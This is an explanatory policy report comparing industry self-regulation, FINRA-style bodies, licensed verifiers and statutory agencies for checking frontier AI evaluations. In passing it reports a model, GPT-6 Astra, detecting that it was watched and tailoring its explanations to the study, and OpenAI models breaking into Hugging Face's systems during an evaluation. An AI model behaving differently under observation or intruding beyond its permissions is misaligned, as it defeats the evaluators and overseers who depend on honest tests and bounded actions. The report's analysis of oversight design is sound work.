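# Self-regulation or statutory authority: who should check frontier AI evaluations

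## What it means to check an AI evaluation, and who could do it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous capabilities (such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), dangerous behaviour (such as entering computer systems without permission) and weaknesses in the safeguards around them. The results of this testing, usually called evaluation, inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what restrictions.

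At present, developers do most of this testing themselves or invite outsiders to do it on the developers' terms. Governments, customers and insurers therefore have to judge how far to believe results from an interested party. In 2026, who should check those results became openly disputed in the United States. Some people want a body funded by the AI industry, while others want one with statutory powers.

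### How an evaluation can mislead

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and published results from its own safety tests. One test was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for models that operate a computer. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that 18.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 3.4% of Astra's. A misaligned outcome is, roughly, one in which the model ignored its instructions or overstepped its limits. Astra's rate is less than a fifth of Sol's, but that comparison could mislead even if nobody falsified anything.

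The test may be weak. The 3.4% describes behaviour on one set of tasks, and it carries over to ordinary use only if the tasks resemble ordinary use and the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI had some reason to doubt the second condition. When it tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, the model began to detect that it was under observation and adjusted its written explanations to suit the study. A model that can detect a test may behave well only because it is being tested. More generally, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

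Checking an evaluation also takes time, because rare failures may not show up in a few runs. Suppose an outside tester repeats the benchmark, Astra's true failure rate is 3.4%, and the runs are independent. If the tester only has time for 20 runs, there is about a 50% chance (0.966^20) of seeing no failures and reporting a clean result. With 100 runs, that chance falls to about 3%.

A company can also report its results selectively. OpenAI disclosed both the improved score and the finding that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Had it published only the score, the statement would have been true but misleading. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

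### Three layers of checking

In the first layer, the developer tests its own model. It knows the model best and needs nobody's permission to look inside. Brundage and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because developers cannot foresee every risk their systems pose to others, and commercial pressure can push safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

In the second layer, an outsider runs tests. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures the properties of a model or a company, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. Writing new computer-use tasks for Astra would be evaluation, while rerunning OpenAI's benchmark to see whether 3.4% was right would be verification. They define a frontier AI audit as a combination of both, with deep access to non-public information. Some outside work is not a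 check. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, notes that companies also bring in third parties for extra expertise or capacity, and that such work is less about assessing safety claims. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States have found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed.

In the third layer, someone checks the outside evaluator, which can be careless, rushed or anxious for the next contract. Its report is then as hard to trust as the developer's own. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board addresses this problem by inspecting the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its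 standards.

### Four institutional forms

Under *voluntary self-regulation*, companies adopt rules and checks and run them without a government supervisor, though they may hire outside auditors. One example is the White House accord that executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Another example is the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026, in which ten AI companies agreed to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

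A *self-regulatory organization* (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members. The standard example of a supervised SRO, meaning one overseen by a public agency, is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This arrangement began with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which left the stock exchanges wide authority to govern themselves and gave the SEC reserve powers. The Maloney Act extended the same approach to trading outside the exchanges. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door, which he hoped never to use (Cato Institute, 2026). In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modeled on FINRA.

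*Licensed private verifiers* are private evaluators that a government licenses or designates under a statute to assess AI systems or their developers. They are often called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the White House accord, by contrast, companies choose their own auditor, and the auditor needs no government licence, a feature that the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes. Lawmakers have taken up compulsory outside audits, which are one part of the licensed-verifier model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, deals with such audits, and Tam's *United States* lists an Illinois requirement for annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

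Finally, a *public agency* can do the testing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, and the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate models itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for something outside these four forms, a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies.

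The table shows the usual allocation of tasks and powers. Individual proposals depart from it.

| | Voluntary self-regulation | Supervised SRO | Licensed private verifiers | Public agency that tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards? | The companies, alone or through an association | The SRO, subject to its supervising agency | The legislature or an agency | The agency, within its statute |
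| Who tests? | Developers and the evaluators they invite | The SRO, or evaluators it appoints | The licensed evaluators | Agency staff or contractors |
| Who pays? | The companies | Member companies, through fees | Usually the developer under test | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy |
| Who can demand access? | Nobody; access depends on agreement | The SRO, from its members | The verifier or the agency, as far as the statute provides | The agency, if a statute says so |
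| Who can stop a release? | Only the developer | The SRO or its supervisor, if the law makes approval a condition of release | The licensing agency or a court, if the statute provides | The agency, if a statute says so |

The term "self-regulation" can confuse because people use it both for voluntary schemes and for supervised SROs. In mid-September 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the three companies' project as a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the US financial regulator. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) made the same comparison. Yet according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the companies intended to launch the body without government oversight. It would then lack the threat of government intervention,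 so it would belong in the first column of the table even if it resembled FINRA in other respects.

A government body may have no statutory powers over the companies whose models it tests. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (created as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and since renamed), and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test frontier models by agreement with the developers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. CAISI is also small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one eighth of UK AISI's budget.

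In June 2026 the US Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Its authority came from trade law, not from any law on testing AI.

### Seven variables of operational design

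Operational design means the rules for how checking is done, whichever body does it. Seven variables matter most: how much access the evaluator gets, how much time they have, who chooses them, who pays them, who may publish the findings, whether anyone rechecks the evaluator's work (back-checks), and what happens after a bad finding.

Access means what an evaluator may see and whom it may question. Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. When the company announced its programme in November, with staff from four outside organisations, critics said the access fell far short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and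 that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them than at higher levels. Auditors could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues do not think is feasible yet.

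Time covers both how long an evaluator has to work and how long its result stays valid. Hassabis's plan and the June executive order each allow up to 30 days before a release or wider sharing; the Gottheimer bill allows 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. Developers keep changing models and the software around them, so Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

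Who chooses the evaluator and who pays it are separate questions, although the developer often does both. A developer that chooses its evaluator can look for a lenient one, and an evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason not to offend the developer. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a member of the research group Redwood writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence. An evaluator that relied on such relationships to survive would have more to lose. The money can also come from taxpayers, philanthropy or a levy on all developers, but each source creates its own dependence.

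Whether outsiders learn of a bad result depends on who may publish it. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Public bodies can also stop publishing. The US government's CAISI stopped releasing its reports on AI systems, and the Associated Press reports that Congress began asking why in August 2026.

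In a back-check, a second party repeats part of an evaluation to find out whether the original result was accurate. For the Astra benchmark, a second evaluator could draw 100 tasks at random, run them under the same conditions and compare the results with the published failure rate of 3.4%. Four failures would be consistent with that rate, but ten would need an explanation.

The consequences of a bad finding can range from none to a ban on release. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The AI Now Institute doubts that penalties alone deter companies this large, which can simply budget for them. It attributes the US Food and Drug Administration's strength to its control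 over entry to the market.

### Three theses

Supporters of industry funding argue that it brings speed and expertise. Companies have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and detailed rules could be obsolete soon after a legislature passes them. Mondaq makes both points in favour of independent assessment over prescriptive regulation. An industry-funded body could also pay the salaries that evaluators of frontier models command.

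The opposing view is that only a statute brings compulsion and accountability. A company can decline to join a voluntary scheme or leave it after an unfavourable finding, but it cannot opt out of a law. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory organisations (SROs) can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to establish a new expert agency. Gottheimer adds that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews.

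The third thesis is that institutional form matters less than design. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy state it most clearly in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. They write that the choice of institutional form "was never the hard part". They accept that a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer, but list five questions it would leave open: independence from its funders, how to handle findings that are themselves national security secrets, legitimacy with allies and the public, access and talent, and the immaturity of the measurements. Their remedies are mostly matters of design. Industry money would pay for shared testing infrastructure but not for writing standards, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Each agreement would tie several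 years of funding to access, including access to models that a company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either.

This last proposal also shows the limit of the thesis, because a contract binds only a company that signs it. Where a company refuses, the advocates of a statute have the better argument. Nguyen and colleagues also say that industry cannot supply its own neutral convener, which is a point about form. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest. Willing parties can write time, choice of evaluator, publication and back-checks into an agreement. Access and consequences are harder to secure that way, because they matter most when the company is unwilling.

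### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

In 2023 an executive order from President Biden imposed a reporting requirement on companies training the largest models. *America is sleepwalking into a permanent DEI bureaucracy that regulates AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the requirement modest. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious state bill. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, from the Technology Policy Institute, points out that the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025, less than two years after creating it. California's transparency law for frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and the voluntary federal testing order followed in June. In July Hassabis made his proposal, and OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an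 internal evaluation. The White House accord came in September, and Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking it.

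## How an industry-funded review body would work

Most plans for an industry-funded review body are modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. FINRA is funded by the industry and has power over it under federal law. All the AI plans would use industry funding, but they differ in how much comparable legal power the body would have, and the two schemes that had advanced furthest by December 2026 would give it none.

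### FINRA's structure

A brokerage firm that wants to trade securities in the United States has to join FINRA. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company issuing shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but a broker has nowhere else to register. A firm that objects to a fee or a finding therefore cannot leave FINRA without giving up its business. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and its rules govern at least one side of nearly every securities transaction in the country. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

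FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent tie to one. The SEC requires public governors to be the majority. Even if all 10 industry governors vote together in a full meeting, they need two public governors to carry a motion.

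FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them while the public comments. Larger changes first need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also delete or add to a rule on its own initiative, but it rarely does.

FINRA examines its members, investigates suspected violations and can impose fines, restitution, suspensions or a permanent bar from the industry. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also bring cases itself if FINRA fails to act. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that critics say FINRA uses its powers too gently against large firms.

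### The Standards Body that Hassabis proposes

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis asks the United States to set up a Standards Body under federal oversight. It is the best-known proposal for an industry-funded review body for AI. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire leading technical staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis does not say how many seats the companies would hold, who would appoint the experts or which federal agency would supervise the body.

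To decide which models to cover, the Standards Body would first choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. A model that met the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its size or nationality and whether or not it published the model's weights (the numerical values anyone would need to run it). Models from start-ups or universities that fell below the thresholds would be exempt. Because the thresholds are based on what a model can do, a dangerous model that was cheap to train could still be covered. However, someone has to run the benchmarks to find out whether a model is covered, and if developers do it themselves, they will have some influence over whether the regime applies to them. Hassabis expects Frontier Lab status to carry prestige, which would give companies a reason to seek it while the scheme is voluntary.

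A Frontier Lab would then share its model with the Standards Body for review "up to 30 days before release". Hassabis's wording sets a maximum, so a company that handed over its model three days before launch would still comply. Kahn's account gives the period as "at least 30 days", which would guarantee the testers a month.

During the review, the Standards Body would test for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests that touch national security. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, it could look for deception and attempts to get around safety restrictions. It would also check practices such as whether the model marks the images it generates and whether people can read its written reasoning.

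At first the Standards Body would develop its tests in consultation with the companies and replace outdated ones perhaps every quarter. But a company that helps write a test can train its model to pass it. To prevent this, Hassabis proposes that the body eventually build up its own technical staff and write secret tests independently of the labs. Until then, a good score would be weaker evidence of safety than it appeared.

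In the last stage, models would have to pass before they could be deployed in the US market. Hassabis says this could follow quickly once the assessment protocol proves effective and robust, but he does not say who would judge that, or by when. Congress would also have to act, because an industry-funded body could not bar models from the market on its own authority. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now heads the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but told Kahn's readers that it needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Without a date or a test for the transition, companies that benefit from the voluntary stage could argue indefinitely that the protocol was not ready.

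Hassabis's plan would nevertheless give the Standards Body the unusual power to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the situation became serious enough. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

### Thomas, Google and the Treasury

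Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before Hassabis's essay. In a second article, in July, Thomas filled in much of what Hassabis leaves open and changed his own design.

In April, Thomas proposed giving every member company a board seat and charging the companies fees to fund the body. In July he preferred elections for the industry seats, so that no single company could push through a rule that mainly hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independent ones. That would keep out people the industry does not respect, but it would also let the industry veto the people who oversee it. Thomas relies on vetoes for the independent governors and the supervising agency to balance the industry's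 veto.

He also proposed funding the body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, rather than through the developers. Those companies would pass the cost on to their customers, and no developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy, so that the industry could not underfund the body and the body could not grow indefinitely. The body would need substantial funding because a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, by Thomas's estimate.

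Thomas's proposal would initially cover any developer with a model that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train. He admits that this measures the scale of training, not capability, and wants a capability test to replace it eventually. The supervising agency would control the threshold, because existing members have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Hassabis gives control of the threshold to the Standards Body.

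Thomas's proposal goes beyond the others most on enforcement. One group of staff would design tests, and a separate group would audit developers from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Models that a company used only internally would also have to pass safety evaluations. In his April article, Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to submit results from further tests before release. If the results were poor, it would have to fix the problem or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law.

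The supervising agency would also push the body to keep writing rules. Thomas argues that without pressure, a self-regulatory organisation's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. Under his proposal, the agency could therefore request a rule on a particular topic by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. He would build the agency from the part of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, that evaluates models before release.

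Google's version gives the central body less testing to do. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it. FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, calls these "independent, voluntary audits" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), so the word "voluntary" is presumably deliberate. Google's models for FARO include FINRA, whose members cannot leave and stay in business, and the American Medical Association, which doctors don't have to join. If the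 audits remain voluntary, FARO resembles FINRA less than the comparison suggests.

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, as Nguyen and colleagues note, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Unnamed sources in the report, which Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, describe an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would set safety standards together. President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and it was unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

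A practical reason to choose the SEC is its long experience of supervising SROs. Kahn overstates this by calling it the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to do so, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises an SRO for the reliability of the power grid. Thomas objects that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearance arrangements it would need to judge tests for cyber or biological threats.

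| | Hassabis's Standards Body | Thomas's SRO (July) | Google's FARO | Bessent plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Mostly industry | Computing providers, through a levy | Industry | Unclear |
| Who governs? | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | A board with an independent majority | Independent and industry representatives | Unclear |
| Who supervises? | The federal government, agency unnamed | An agency built from part of CAISI | A federal agency | The SEC |
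| Who tests? | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The body's staff | Auditors, under FARO's oversight | Unclear |
| Must developers submit? | Not at first | Yes | Audits voluntary, in Google's summary | Unclear |

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Standards Authority

The industry already has a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which describes itself in *Our purpose* as "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions and actions" on AI safety. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it in April 2026. He calls it a "proto-SRO" and proposes that the government recognise it as the official one. Unlike FINRA, it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Its members can share methods and agree on good practice, but the Forum cannot fine a member that ignores those agreements or stop it from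 releasing a model.

On 13 September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been in talks about a body of their own. This was a change of course for OpenAI in particular. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had asked for a stronger CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier safety. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported.

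The companies originally wanted the review body to have federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled because too few officials in the Trump administration backed a draft executive order. The companies then decided to create the body without federal oversight, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody had set out what enforcement powers it would have.

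The companies were still discussing whether the authority would only write standards or also test models itself, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bangladeshi newspaper's second-hand account of The Information's reporting. A body that only writes standards must rely on somebody else's measurements, while one that also tests needs access to unreleased models and a great deal of computing power.

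The Standards Authority does not appear to have launched as of 4 December 2026, so it is premature to describe it as a functioning regulator. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed only that work was under way. On 24 September The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. Neither the companies nor any established news organisation is known to have confirmed a launch since.

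### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September had signatures and, from December, deadlines. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and it fits on one page. It creates no central review body. Each company would instead arrange four layers of checking for itself, which The National Law Review describes as follows:

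- Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls and the monitoring.
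- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the internal and external reports and makes sure that management deals with the problems.

Banks and listed companies use much the same structure. Its advantages are that a safety team can take a problem to directors who do not run the product, and an outsider can contradict the safety team. But the accord does not specify who qualifies as independent, what the auditor must test, or what the committee must do about a serious finding. Companies need not publish the reports. The accord also leaves open who will audit the AI auditors, a question Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. Avani Desai runs an assessment firm that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

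On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. In a statement reported by CNA, the White House asked them for an internal team, an external auditor and an announced process for introducing internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. This order is awkward because a company could hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor would apply. The auditor could use that month to help shape better standards, but it would then be assessing a system it had helped design.

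Supporters argue that the accord has more force than its voluntary form suggests. The Cato Institute raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could punish companies that break their public promises. US law already prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. If a developer falsely claimed that an independent auditor had tested its controls, the FTC could bring a case without a new AI law.

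The argument works well for specific promises, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December, because whether a company has kept them is a question of fact. It works badly for the accord's central commitment to "robust" internal controls, because a company with weak controls can say that it considers them robust. The Cato Institute itself asks who would decide whether they are. The new dates help the FTC somewhat, but because they were made public in a White House statement, a company that missed one could argue about exactly what it had promised. For the board meeting, companies promised only to aim for the date.

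The FTC would also have to discover that a developer had broken a promise, which is harder when audit reports stay private. It could not enforce the accord against a developer that had never signed it. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, but concedes that this would take time. It also notes that nobody has said what sanctions would apply, or whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. If only public promises are enforceable, companies also have a reason to promise less.

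The FTC is therefore a useful check on false claims but a poor substitute for a supervisor. It can act when a company falsely claims to have met a standard, but it cannot use the accord to make the standard stricter. The accord leaves room for firmer rules: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### FINRA without the SEC

Suppose the Standards Authority requires every new model to pass a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a member's model fails two weeks before launch. The developer disputes the result and wants to go ahead.

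Under the full FINRA template, the developer would have to comply or appeal. Leaving would not help, because membership would be a condition of doing business. If the review body's staff hesitated to confront one of its largest members, the supervising agency could act in their place. Without that agency and the statute, the developer could release the model anyway. The review body could then withdraw a certificate or criticise the company in public, if its own rules allowed. The developer might lose some customers, but it would weigh that loss against the revenue from a launch.

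Without government supervision, the body's rules could suffer as well as their enforcement. The SEC can strengthen a weak FINRA rule, and the public can comment before a major change takes effect. The Standards Authority's founders would be free to write the cyberattack test so that their own models passed. Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, already accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. A supervised body would have to hear that complaint and defend its rules to a government agency, while an unsupervised one could ignore it and change the make-up of its board if the independent members became troublesome. It would also lack the antitrust protection that a statute can give competitors who agree on common rules.

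A body without government supervision could still pay high salaries, develop tests, collect incident reports and train auditors, and a later law could adopt what it had built. To add some compulsion in the meantime, Thomas proposes that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national security. CAISI would approve the resulting guidelines, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed them. This would restore a government check on the rules and give companies a financial reason to comply, although a developer that didn't want federal contracts could still stay out.

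An industry body without a supervisor would not protect its members from political pressure. The export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June did not depend on supervising any standards body. Some companies may still see the lack of a supervisor as an advantage, because Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, which would leave any supervisor open to political pressure.

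## What a statute can give an evaluator

The US government tests frontier models only when their developers agree. No statute entitles its testing centre, CAISI, to see a model, and the executive order of June 2026 did not change that. But several laws and bills give evaluators rights that do not depend on the developer's consent. Some cover only the documents about a model, while others would let a government keep the model off the market.

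### Testing by agreement

An executive order directs federal agencies. It can place a duty on a private company only where an existing statute allows it, which is why President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act for its reporting requirement. President Trump's June 2026 order provides only for voluntary access.

Suppose CAISI's staff find that a new model can plan a cyberattack, and they ask for training records to learn why. The developer can refuse. It can also end the tests or release the model immediately, and CAISI cannot fine it for either. The government may have leverage from other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. But those controls restrict who may receive a technology and do not give testers a right to examine it.

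Members of Congress have considered giving CAISI more authority. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes a discussion draft of June 2026 that would have made CAISI the main licensing authority for private evaluators of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, moves the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, while CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

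### Direct testing under the EU AI Act

The European Commission has held much stronger powers over providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Four articles of the EU AI Act set them out.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

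Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider meet its obligations under the Act, or reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 backs the Commission's requests with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information is itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission can penalise a provider for keeping evaluators out without first proving that the model is dangerous. CAISI has no equivalent power to fine providers.

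Under the Act, a provider can put a general-purpose model on the market without waiting for the Commission's approval. Providers of the most capable models must test them, and the Commission checks that work through its own evaluation, often after release. Enforcement began only four months before December 2026, too recently to show how the Commission would deal with a large provider that resisted.

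### Compulsory private audits in Illinois

A legislature can also require audits by private firms. Illinois did so in July 2026 with SB 315, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

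The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed by the state Senate, requires each of these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Once a year, an outside auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and the related duties, and assess the developer's internal controls.

This is a compliance audit, so a developer with a weak framework could pass it. If a developer commits in its framework to one week of tests for biological risk before each major release, the auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests and followed its own procedure afterwards. The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether one week was long enough, or to run the tests again.

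The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published in redacted form. The developer may impose security measures, such as banning copying or requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. These measures protect trade secrets but can slow the auditor down, and the Act provides no quick way to settle disputes about them.

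The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The developer therefore cannot offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor the following year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence but does not need a state licence. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a requirement that is demanding in accounting but has little content in AI auditing because the field has yet to agree on its standards.

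Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for the report, the developer may still redact it. The developer could therefore edit a serious finding before the state sees it, although it must describe and justify what it removed. The audit provisions do not give anyone the power to delay a release.

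### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an annual compliance audit much like Illinois's. For the largest companies, it adds a second check by a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would have to judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois auditor does not do.

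The compliance audit applies to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The IVO assessment applies to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. Both groups must also have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model that was cheap to train would stay outside the regime. Hassabis's capability thresholds would avoid that problem.

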